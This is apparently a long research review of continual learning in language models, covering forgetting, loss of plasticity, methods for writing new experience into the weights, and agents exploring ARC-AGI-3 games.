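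A good part of the damage came from the output embeddings, the rows of weights the model uses to score candidate tokens, one row per token. Most English tokens are never the right answer in Korean text, so every training step pushes their scores down slightly. Adam, the usual algorithm for turning gradients into weight changes, divides each weight's update by the typical size of its gradient, so a tiny push that always goes the same way becomes a full-sized step. The rows for the absent tokens therefore drift steadily, which makes the model worse at English.

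Changing one of Adam's settings for only this layer prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight test settings, usually without slowing the learning of Korean. With the change, the 410-million-parameter model forgot less on average than the 1.4-billion-parameter model did without it. Some of the forgetting in small models therefore comes from the training method rather than their size. In a separate comparison on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1% replay prevented 28% of the forgetting, the new setting prevented 70%, and both together prevented 80%. The change helps less when the new data use familiar vocabulary, because the damage then occurs in the body of the network, where the same weights hold old and new knowledge.

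Other studies find little or no benefit from size:

- In *RL's Razor* (2025), models of every size lost much of their earlier ability when researchers fine-tuned them to high accuracy on science questions.
- *CapTrack* (2026) grouped models from several families by size and found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting. Smaller models did clearly worse on a few abilities, such as citing sources.
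- *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) cites a study in which forgetting got worse as language models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study holds constant. Han and colleagues gave every model the same amount of new text, and large models do well under that condition. *RL's Razor* measures how much a model forgets in reaching high accuracy on a new task, and size hardly affects the result. An employer would care more about this second measure, because an assistant that remembers everything but has only half learned the new job isn't much use. Average loss can also miss the collapse of a single ability, which *CapTrack* would detect.

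### Lampinen's argument from training in stages

Lampinen thinks continual-learning research focused on the wrong problem because it spent too long on small networks. Developers already train language models in a sequence of very different stages, as the Olmo 3 team did. Lampinen argues that if language models still suffered severe interference or loss of plasticity, "these training pipelines simply would not work".

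He credits scale and pretraining first, along with ordinary precautions. Developers often ease the change between stages with intermediate data, and penalise a model during reinforcement learning if its outputs stray too far from the original model's. He also points to studies in which a network that had apparently forgotten a task still contained most of the relevant information, and could perform the task again after researchers retrained only its output layer. This fits well with the drifting output embeddings in the Korean experiment, although Han and colleagues recovered less than 5% of the loss when they tried to edit the drifted rows.

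The argument rules out severe forgetting over a few stages, but milder losses still occur. In the smaller Olmo 3 model, reinforcement learning greatly improved instruction following but slightly reduced performance in mathematics. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each domain before combining them. This would make sense if the domains interfered with each other, but DeepSeek may have had other reasons.

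A model that learned at work would go through many more stages of training. Suppose each stage removed 1% of what remained of some old ability. After five stages, 95% would be left, and the loss would be hard to notice. After 250 stages, one for each working day of a year, only 8% would be left. The losses might not compound like this, and replay could stop them, but the success of a five-stage pipeline doesn't show that a model could go through hundreds of stages without serious forgetting. Developers also choose the data for each stage, test the model afterwards and go back to an earlier copy if something has broken, whereas children learn incrementally without being able to return to an earlier state.

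Lampinen says that scale has reduced interference but not eliminated it. He considers cumulative transfer the greater weakness, because models benefit less from their earlier learning than a mathematician does when learning a new field.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can retain everything it has learned and still get worse at learning. A ReLU unit, for example, outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. If training changes the unit's weights so that its input is negative for every example, its output and gradient are always zero. No later example can reactivate it, and a network with many such units has fewer left to learn with. Weights that grow very large can also slow learning, because each update changes them relatively little.

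In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues tested for loss of plasticity with very long series of tasks. In one series, a network learned to tell apart two categories of photograph, then two others, and so on. The researchers scored only how well it learned each new pair, not whether it remembered the old ones. In their 2023 preprint, accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear network achieves. In separate experiments with handwritten digits, smaller networks began to decline sooner than larger ones.

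Their remedy is continual backpropagation, which trains the network in the normal way while keeping a running score of how much each hidden unit contributes. It periodically resets a few of the least useful units, giving them new random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero so that the reset hardly disturbs the network's current behavior. The network therefore always has some fresh units. Sutton believes the method's ideas could also solve forgetting, but that needs separate evidence because the method targets loss of plasticity.

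Even a single early phase of training can impair later learning. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained image classifiers first on pictures with random labels, then on mostly correct ones. Small networks never fully recovered, while sufficiently large ones ended up almost as accurate as if they had started with the correct labels.

The advantage didn't carry over to language models when the data grew along with the model. Harwani and Zheng trained models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones more text. The first half of each training run was either English or other data, such as code or Finnish, and the second half was mostly English. At all three sizes, the models that started with other data finished with a substantially higher loss on English. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models that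 started with English saw about twice as much of it. Harwani and Zheng say each half was long enough for the models to largely converge, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Mixing some of the later English into the first half narrowed the gap in the billion-parameter models. This is like replay in reverse, and developers can do it only because they know what the model will learn next.

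### Eight languages in rotation

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, ran the most direct test of scale. They trained eight GPT-style Transformers, with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters, on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn. Each cycle had 5 billion tokens per language, and training ran for up to 48 cycles.

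After each cycle, the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell. They discarded the copy, so Vietnamese stayed new to the model. At first, training on other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese faster, as cumulative transfer would predict. The 314-million-parameter model improved by more than 1.5%. Eventually every model learned more slowly. The onset in the table is the point where a model's learning speed peaked.

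| Parameters (millions) | Language blocks before onset | Tokens before onset (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 6,100 |
| 12 | 6 | 30 | 2,500 |
| 27 | 16 | 80 | 2,900 |
| 39 | 18 | 90 | 2,300 |
| 53 | 54 | 270 | 5,000 |
| 83 | 54 | 270 | 3,200 |
| 106 | 62 | 310 | 2,900 |
| 314 | 118 | 590 | 1,900 |

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a power law to these onsets:

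T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

T is the number of language blocks before the decline begins, and P is the number of parameters. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the number of parameters multiplies T by only about 1.8. The researchers conclude that scaling has diminishing returns and cannot prevent loss of plasticity on its own.

The eventual decline is better supported than the exponent. All eight models declined eventually, but eight points are too few to estimate the exponent precisely. Its standard error is 0.10, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.58 to 1.08, so the delay might grow in proportion to model size. The points also scatter widely. The models with 5 and 12 million parameters had the same onset as each other, as did those with 53 and 83 million.

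The decline is also gradual. The 27-million-parameter model learned Vietnamese fastest after about 80 billion tokens, and it took until 320 billion for it to learn more slowly than it had after the first cycle.

Language models can lose plasticity even without abrupt switches between tasks, which some researchers have blamed for the problem. Most experiments use such switches, but they are rare in real life. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept all eight languages mixed together while training their three smallest models, and these models also declined. The 27-million-parameter model became slower to learn than at its first test after about 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages changed abruptly, so abrupt changes may speed up the decline.

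Lampinen notes that layer normalisation and weight decay, both routine in language-model training, can substantially reduce loss of plasticity, but plasticity declined in this experiment even though the models had both. The usual symptoms of plasticity loss did not explain the decline either. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model had become nearly inactive, but in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost plasticity badly, the share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while learning kept getting slower. Resetting inactive units, as continual backpropagation does, might therefore only partly solve the problem in Transformers, though the experiment did not test this.

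### How far frontier models are from the decline

The largest model in the experiment has about a hundredth as many parameters as the larger Olmo 3, so any forecast for current models is a long extrapolation. Fine-tuning work by Springer and colleagues, which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite, provides one check. The power law predicts onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model, and Springer and colleagues found that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than about 2 trillion. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the law predicts onset at 9 trillion tokens, and Springer and colleagues found no consistent decline in such models at 2 trillion.

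Taken at face value, the formula suggests that some released models are already past their peak. A model with 8 billion parameters would begin to decline after about 10 trillion tokens, and LLaMA-3 8B was trained on around 15 trillion. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model would begin to decline after about 32 trillion, but it was trained on fewer than 6 trillion. The difference comes mostly from how much text each developer used per parameter.

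The same ratio of parameters to training data matters in the Korean experiment and in Harwani and Zheng's work. Large models hold up well when the ratio is high, but their advantage shrinks when the data grow too. Developers usually add training data when they make a model bigger, so a bigger model isn't automatically better protected.

For a model learning a single job, loss of plasticity seems a distant problem. Patel's upper estimate for six months of work was 100 million tokens, or 200 million a year. By this formula, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 could work at that rate for more than 100,000 years before it began to learn more slowly. A model trained on the conversations of millions of users would reach that point much sooner, although its developer could restart from an earlier copy and retrain it on the accumulated data. Forgetting is a more immediate problem, because Han and colleagues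 measured it after 40 million tokens, which is less than three months of work by Patel's upper estimate.

The 100,000-year figure is based on the assumption that a year of one firm's invoices and emails reduces a network's ability to learn no more than the same amount of varied text in eight languages. Repetitive data could reduce that ability much sooner, and we can't tell from the experiments so far whether it does.

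## Whether new experience can be written into the weights

Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that the main weakness of large language models is now cumulative transfer, not interference. The models can often learn a new task within the context window, but developers have no general method for carrying what a model learns there into later work.

The second camp proposes training new experience into the weights. Several recent methods do this with far less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning causes. Tests of these methods mainly show that a model can retain new facts and skills, and give much less evidence that retaining them helps it learn the next thing.

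### Five historical figures who play chess

A fine-tuned model can remember every training example and still fail to draw simple conclusions from them. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland (2025) gave people and language models the same material, based on invented rankings of five American historical figures by skill at chess. A ranking might run, from best to worst, Lincoln, Einstein, Roosevelt, Presley and Kennedy. Learners saw only true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein", and each pair of names always appeared in the same order.

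The test covered all ten possible pairs in both orders. Some statements reversed a pair the learners had seen ("Einstein is better than Lincoln"). Others required them to combine pairs, for example to compare Lincoln with Roosevelt.

Of 72 people, 54 learned the original statements well enough for the researchers to include their test results. The researchers also fine-tuned three open models with about 70 billion parameters each, using low-rank adaptation, and separately tested the same models with the statements in their context. People took about ten passes through the material to reach 90% accuracy. Fine-tuning took 35 passes, and models with the material in context needed at most two.

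On the test, people averaged 90% when the ranking put Einstein above Presley and 86% when it put Presley above Einstein. The fine-tuned models averaged 79% and 73%. They got the original statements right but did no better than chance on the reversed ones. Models with the statements in context did better than fine-tuned models but still worse than people, and their prior associations with Einstein and Presley still affected their answers.

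The people who organised the material into a ranking did best. Without being told to, 29 of the 54 said they kept an explicit ranking in mind while learning, and 37 said they used one during the test. These "rankers", as Han and McClelland call them, were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the others, and faster, because they could read any answer off a single list. The others had to recall separate pairs and combine them. Llama 3.1 70B hadn't made a ranking for itself, but it answered every question correctly when the researchers put the finished ranking in its context.

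The comparison slightly favours people, because it leaves out the 18 people who didn't learn the statements well enough. The models also date from 2024, and their fine-tuning only rewarded them for producing "true" or "false". It gave them no chance to work anything out from the statements during training, which newer methods partly provide.

### One earthquake, from context to weights

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use a model's ability to learn in context to train its own weights. The same network serves as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question along with helpful material, such as a worked answer, while the student sees only the question. Training makes the student's responses more like the teacher's:

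L(θ) = KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c) )

Here x is the question, c is the extra material, π_θ(· | x) is the student's probability distribution over responses and π(· | x, c) is the teacher's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero when they match.

In one experiment, the researchers taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. They collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles and asked GPT-5 to write 100 questions and answers for each article. One such question is which regions the 2025 Myanmar earthquake affected.

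The student first answers without the article. Suppose that when it comes to name a region, it gives Mandalay a probability of 0.2 and Yangon 0.8. The teacher has the article and the correct answer in its context, and at the same point in the student's response it gives Mandalay 0.9 and Yangon 0.1. The divergence there is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36. The training program then adjusts all the student's weights slightly to reduce it. By the time the student gives Mandalay a probability of 0.7, the divergence has fallen to about 0.15. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, so the teacher improves too. After about four passes through the questions, the student can answer from its weights alone. (In practice, the researchers got the best results by swapping the two distributions in the formula.)

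The student trains on its own responses, so the teacher corrects mistakes the student actually makes. The teacher's answers also stay fairly close to the model's usual behaviour, which limits the damage to the rest of the model's knowledge.

| Method | Direct questions with every detail right (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 |
| Training on the articles' text | 9 | 7 |
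| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Original model with the right article in context | 91 | 100 |

The self-distilled model correctly answered almost all indirect questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025, so it had learned more than a set of replies. Still, the original model did slightly better when it was given the right article. For facts like these, the advantage of changing the weights is that nobody has to find the article and process it again.

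The method also needs well-prepared lessons. When the teacher saw the article without the worked answer, the student's accuracy on direct questions dropped from 89% to 75%. A new employee, by contrast, can learn from a memo without 100 accompanying questions and answers. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method that gives the teacher feedback, such as error messages, instead of a worked answer. That would suit learning on the job better, since a coding agent already gets error messages.

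Self-distillation can teach skills as well as facts. When Shenfeld and colleagues used it to train the model on chemistry questions, the model's chemistry score rose from 32.1 to 70.2, while its average on six general tests fell only from 65.5 to 64.5. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the chemistry score to 66.2 but reduced the general average to 53.4. When they taught one model chemistry, tool use and medical reasoning in turn, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, but ordinary fine-tuning did not. They also trained the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model on medical answers without reasoning. Self-distillation raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 23.5%.

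Scale helps self-distillation because a model that learns better in context makes a better teacher. On chemistry, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but it did four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. If that trend continues, larger models will be easier to teach after release, although their weights will still have to change.

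Self-distillation takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. It can also leave the model with odd habits, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text..." when there is no text. A more serious limitation is that the researchers had trouble using it to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step. The method keeps the model close to its old behaviour, which protects existing skills but makes very different behaviour hard to teach.

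### Models that write their own lessons

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model prepare its own training material. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model read a passage and listed some of its implications. The training program then fine-tuned small low-rank layers on the passage and the list, and the updated model answered questions about the passage without seeing it.

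Reinforcement learning improves the lists. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five lists, and the researchers train and test a separate copy of the model on each. They then train the model to write more like the list that produced the best copy. After two rounds of this, they tested how well the model learned from a single passage:

| Training material | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
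| None | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 |
| Passage and the model's own list, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 |
| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 |
| Passage and the model's own list, after reinforcement learning | 47.0 |

Practice on some passages therefore made the model better at learning from other passages, which is a limited form of cumulative transfer. However, engineers arranged the practice and supplied the questions used to judge it. Testing a single list took 30 to 45 seconds because it required fine-tuning and evaluating a whole model.

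When Zweiger and colleagues updated one model on a series of passages, it didn't learn to retain earlier information, and its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined.

The researchers also tried the idea on visual puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. Here a 1-billion-parameter model chose how to rotate, flip or resize the example grids, and which settings to use when training on them. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its plans led to a correct answer, up from 20%. Putting the examples in the prompt without training on them produced no correct answers. But there were only eight test puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones that a model of this size could solve with the right plan.

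### Facts in context and facts in the weights

These experiments help explain why studies disagree about whether models infer more from facts in context or from the same facts after fine-tuning. In Han and McClelland's experiment, putting the facts in context worked better. In the disaster experiment, training on the raw articles gave 7% on indirect questions, while putting the right article in context gave 100%. But Zweiger and colleagues cite a controlled study by Lampinen and others in which fine-tuning on a fact's implications could do better than learning in context.

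The important difference seems to be whether a statement's implications are worked out before the weights change. A model can compare two statements in its context when answering a question. Training on each statement separately mostly makes the model more likely to produce that statement, which may not help it answer a question that reverses the statement or combines it with another. If the training data already include the reversed and combined statements, the model learns those too.

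The number of implications to write out grows quickly, however. A ranking of five people has ten pairs and a ranking of 100 has 4,950, and most knowledge has uses that nobody can list in advance. Lampinen similarly objects that developers can't train a model on unlimited synthetic documents. The rankers in the chess experiment instead found one compact form from which every answer followed, but Han and McClelland's fine-tuned models showed no sign of doing the same.

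### Changing only a few memory slots

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) limit how much of the network a new fact can change. They replace one of the middle feedforward layers in a 1.3-billion-parameter Transformer with a memory of a million slots. The network looks up only a few of these slots for each token.

Even so, updating every slot the network looks up causes a lot of forgetting, because some slots hold grammar or other general knowledge. The researchers therefore score each slot i with a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words:

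score(i) = (share of current lookups that go to i) × log[ (B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1) ]

B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text (here 1,000), and bᵢ is the number of those batches that use slot i. If all 1,000 use it, the logarithm is zero and the slot stays frozen. If only nine use it, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training changes only the slots with the highest scores. Like elastic weight consolidation, this protects what the network already relies on, but by leaving most of the memory unchanged. Changing 25 slots was enough for the network to learn one fact, that a cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna.

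The researchers taught the network 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using many paraphrases of each and updating up to 500 slots per step. Its score on a separate set of factual questions fell by 11%. An ordinary network's score fell by 71% with low-rank adaptation and by 89% with full fine-tuning. The differences are smaller in absolute terms, because the ordinary network seems to have started at only about 0.14 out of 1. The researchers also used different training algorithms, choosing the best for each method, but sparse updates still caused less forgetting when every method used the same one.

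The original experiments used a network pretrained with the memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing pretrained models and reports little forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning badly damaged the models' performance on mathematics problems. Both papers focus on factual questions, for which looking up a document would often be enough. Lin and colleagues would like agents to get better at coding through experience, which is harder to do by retrieving documents, but they haven't tested this.

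### Learning while reading

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, let a model's weights change as it reads. Their Transformer can attend directly only to the last 8,000 tokens. After every block of about 1,000 tokens, it takes a training step on the text it has just read:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η∇ℓᵢ(Wᵢ₋₁)

W stands for the weights that can change, ℓᵢ is the average next-token loss on block i, and η is the step size. Reading 128,000 tokens involves about 128 updates. These change only feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network, each of which is paired with a fixed layer that preserves knowledge from pretraining.

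Before release, the researchers choose the starting weights, W₀, to minimize the model's average loss as it updates itself in this way. This is a small version of the outer loop that Dupoux and colleagues propose, because it selects starting weights by how well the model learns from them. But each "life" is at most 128,000 tokens long and consists only of reading.

At 3 billion parameters, the model predicted the text of long books slightly better than an ordinary Transformer that could attend to the whole context, and it processed 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast. But it was very bad at recalling exact details. It retrieved a pass key hidden in 128,000 tokens 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the ordinary Transformer. Compressing experience into weights preserved what was useful for prediction but lost most details that looked irrelevant. A model that learned a job this way might pick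 up a firm's writing style but would still need to look up invoice numbers in files.

The changes are also lost after each document, when the model returns to W₀, so reading one book doesn't help it with the next. Tandon and colleagues note that people don't reset their minds like this, and cite work on robots in which keeping the changes led to a much larger improvement. Their method is also slow to train, taking 3.4 times as long as an ordinary Transformer on short texts.

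Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) proposes a wider range of learning speeds by treating a network as a set of learning processes that each update at their own rate. One part might change every few sentences and another only after millions of tokens, so that memories could last for different lengths of time. The researchers built an architecture called Hope, which combines this kind of memory with a self-modifying version of Titans, and they report better continual learning and long-context reasoning. They regard forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, because a network of limited size has to make room for new information.

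Lampinen points out that connections in the brain change over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime, whereas a language model has a sharp boundary between its current context and its weights. He thinks removing that boundary might be necessary for cumulative learning. But he also thinks existing methods might be enough once developers combine them, so that models take notes, retrieve them and later distill them into the weights.

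### Turning a document into an adapter

Self-distillation has to train the model anew for each set of lessons. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, a project at the company Sakana AI, train a second network to predict what the result of such training would be. This second network, with 309 million parameters, receives the frozen model's internal representation of a document and produces an adapter, a set of small changes to the model's weights:

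W′ = W + αBA

Here W is one of the model's original weight matrices, B and A are much smaller matrices that the second network produces, and α is a scaling factor. The second network is trained on many documents, with the same kind of objective as self-distillation, to produce adapters that make the model answer as if a given document were in its context.

On short passages, a 2-billion-parameter model with the adapter scored 82.5% as high as it did with the passage in context. Writing the adapter took less than a second, while ordinary distillation took more than 100 seconds and gave worse results. The savings grow with longer texts. For a 128,000-token document, the adapter needed less than 50 megabytes of extra memory when answering, compared with over 12 gigabytes for the original text.

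Each document gets its own adapter, and a long document gets a larger one, made by joining the adapters for its parts. This is closer to efficient storage than to cumulative learning, because the network that writes the adapters doesn't improve from one document to the next. Charakorn and colleagues also suspect that an adapted model may assume every later question is about the document, which would be a nuisance at work, where most questions would be about something else.

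### New training or a new architecture?

Most of these methods leave the Transformer largely as it is.

| Method | Weights that change | Network design | Largest model tested (parameters) | Changes persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | All | Unchanged | 14 billion | Yes |
| Self-adapting models | Small added layers | Unchanged | 7 billion | Yes |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Selected memory slots | One layer replaced | 1.3 billion | Yes |
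| End-to-end test-time training | Some feedforward layers | Slightly modified | 3 billion | No, reset for each document |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Small added layers | Unchanged, with a second network | 7 billion | Yes, as a saved adapter |

Self-distillation and self-adapting models support the second camp most clearly, because both make lasting changes to ordinary Transformers by training them differently. Doc-to-LoRA also supports it, because the original model stays intact. Sparse memory fine-tuning changes the architecture, but if developers can add memory layers to existing models, they don't need to build a different kind of learner from scratch.

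End-to-end test-time training is harder to classify. When Tandon and colleagues switched off the updates, their modified network had almost the same loss as an ordinary Transformer (2.825 against 2.827), so the improvement came from learning during use. This supports the third camp's idea that developers should select a network for how well it keeps learning, but not the claim that AI needs a new network design. Hope is a better example of a new architecture, and its self-modifying parts bring it closer to the third camp than anything in the table.

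None of these results rules out the first camp's view. In the disaster and Doc-to-LoRA experiments, models with the right document in context did better than models that had to rely on changed weights. But those tests used facts that someone had already written down, and notes and retrieval should work best for such facts. A fairer test of changing the weights would use a skill that is hard to describe, and compare a model trained on practice with one that had the same practice in its context.

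### How far the tests go

The largest test is *Internalizer*, from October 2026, which uses the same basic approach as Doc-to-LoRA on a version of DeepSeek V4 with 284 billion parameters. The second network converts documents of up to 4,096 tokens into adapters. The adapted model was then tested without the original document. Given the correct text up to each point, its first choice for the next token was right 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than the original model's. This shows that the approach can work on a very large model, but the test measured whether the model could reproduce a document, not whether it could use the information in it. The developers call their system a basis to build on and say the next step is to test it on real tasks.

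Long sequences of updates have mainly been tested on much smaller models. Shenfeld and colleagues taught three skills in a row. Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 facts in one experiment and used 1,824 document excerpts in another. That is a good number of updates, but they were all of the same kind. A model that worked at a firm for a year would have to learn a mix of facts, skills, corrections and policy changes, and some of these would contradict earlier lessons.

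Putting such a system into a product also raises practical problems. Lampinen points out that frequent updates, or different updates for each user, are expensive and technically difficult. A firm would probably not want lessons from its work to reach its competitors, so they couldn't all share one constantly updated model. Small adapters would make separate copies cheaper, but someone would still have to check that each update hadn't damaged the model.

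Cumulative transfer needs its own test. For two tasks, A and B, researchers could measure it as

transfer = (score on B after learning A and then B) − (score on B after learning B alone)

with the same amount of training on B in both cases. A positive result would mean that learning A had helped with B. The sequences that Shenfeld, Lin and Zweiger's teams ran mainly measured whether a model still knew A after learning B. Chemistry, tool use and medicine also have too little in common to make a good test of transfer. The evidence for a positive result is modest so far. Zweiger's model got better at studying new passages, and the largest model in the eight-language experiment learned Vietnamese slightly faster after training on other languages. A model could remember everything about its first 99 clients and still take just as long to understand the hundredth.

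## Whether agents can learn an unfamiliar environment by exploring it

In nearly all the experiments on updating weights, people decided what the model would study, whereas children decide much of this for themselves. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether AI agents can do something similar in games whose rules they haven't been told. In March 2026, the best agents failed almost completely. By September, an agent with fixed weights was finishing games in fewer moves than the typical human player.

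### How children choose what to explore

Infants investigate things that surprise them. In *Observing the Unexpected Enhances Infants' Learning and Exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) showed 11-month-olds a toy that seemed to pass through a solid wall or to hang in midair. Infants who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang it on a surface, testing whether it was solid. Those who had seen it hang in midair tended to drop it, testing whether it would fall.

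Older children also explore to find out which of two causes produces an effect. In *Serious Fun* (2007), Schulz and Bonawitz gave preschoolers a box with two levers and two pop-up puppets. Some children saw each lever raise its own puppet. Others saw both levers go down together, so they couldn't tell which lever did what. When the researchers brought out a new toy, the first group mostly switched to it, while the second group kept playing with the box.

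Surprise alone would be a poor guide for exploration, because some things remain surprising however long a child studies them. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin found in 2012 that seven- and eight-month-olds looked away soonest from sequences that were either very predictable or very unpredictable. In *Infants Tailor Their Attention to Maximize Learning* (2020), Poli, Serino and colleagues calculated how much an ideal learner would learn from each picture in a series, and found that eight-month-olds were more likely to look away when there was little left to learn. These results suggest that infants prefer problems on which they are improving, though looking time is an indirect measure of preference.

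### Practising where the error is falling

Learning-progress exploration turns this preference into an algorithm. The learner records its error on every attempt at every task and calculates

progress = (average error over the previous window) − (average error over the latest window)

It then practises the task with the most progress. Now and then it picks a task at random, in case another one has become learnable. Suppose a robot has three tasks and each window covers 100 attempts:

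| Task | Error in previous window | Error in latest window | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cup (mastered) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Stacking two blocks (learnable) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Predicting a coin toss (impossible) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The learning-progress robot chooses the blocks, and if it makes one choice in ten at random, it spends about 93% of its attempts on them. A robot that looked for the largest error would keep choosing the coin toss, and one that looked for the smallest would keep picking up the cup. When the learning-progress robot can stack two blocks reliably, its progress on that task falls to zero and it moves on. By then it may have started to improve at stacking three blocks, which was too hard before, so its abilities can emerge in an order that nobody planned.

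In 2007, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner tested whether a robot dog could learn by exploring a baby's play mat. Its movements seemed aimless at first, but later it concentrated on biting and hitting the toys that responded to those actions. Nobody rewarded it for doing so, although the researchers had chosen the small set of movements it could make.

With 100 coin tosses in each window, luck typically shifts the measured progress by about 0.07. With four tosses, it shifts it by about 0.35, which is more than the real progress on the blocks. Short windows therefore lead the learner to pursue tasks where its apparent progress is only luck, while long ones make it slow to notice that a task has become learnable.

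Reinforcement learning of language models uses a similar but cruder method. Olmo 3's procedure discarded prompts on which every attempt scored the same, so it skipped problems the model always solved or never solved. But it would have kept the coin toss, because some guesses succeed by luck and others fail.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to test exploration directly. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, the benchmark has 135 games, 25 of them public. The screen is a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, an agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The model's only instructions are that it is playing a game and should win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely on the core knowledge of objects, space and agents that infants show very early.

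One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. An agent has to learn how to get around, then how fights with the guards work, then how the patrols move. Every game starts with an easy introductory level, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The benchmark therefore tests cumulative transfer, but only between levels of the same game.

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people playing the game for the first time:

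S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent takes on a level, and h is the human baseline, the median number of actions among people who completed the level. Thinking doesn't count as an action. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and an agent earns nothing for levels it doesn't finish. Another rule keeps very efficient play on a few levels from making up for unfinished ones.

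Suppose an agent completes four levels of a five-level game. It matches people on levels 1 and 3 but needs twice as many actions on levels 2 and 4, which earns it 0.25 on each. Its score is (1 + 0.5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/15, or about 37%.

Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error. In an early preview of the benchmark, the winning program tried moves by brute force, skipping those that had no visible effect. Its developer said on Scarfe's podcast that its performance collapsed once the organisers began to score efficiency.

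### From half a percent to nearly everything

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March, no frontier model reached 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% under the original scoring rule. The foundation revised the rule in April, which put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. If the games had five levels, an agent that finished only the introductory level of each one, as efficiently as people, would have scored 6.7%, so the models were failing almost from the start.

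The table gives scores on the semi-private games, which the foundation keeps hidden and uses to test commercial models. The two harnesses differ in what information they let a model keep between moves.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16 | |
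| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By December | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December | 81.2 | |

The last three rows are less certain than the others because they come from a second-hand source, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a technology news site's report on results the foundation released on 4 December.

With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

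This is evidence that a model can learn quickly from little experience without changing its weights. But the comparison favours the model in some ways. A model can think for as long as its developer will pay for, while the people played about nine games in a 90-minute session. They also earned a $5 bonus for each game they completed, which gave them a reason to finish but not to use fewer moves. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13 plus any bonus for a person.

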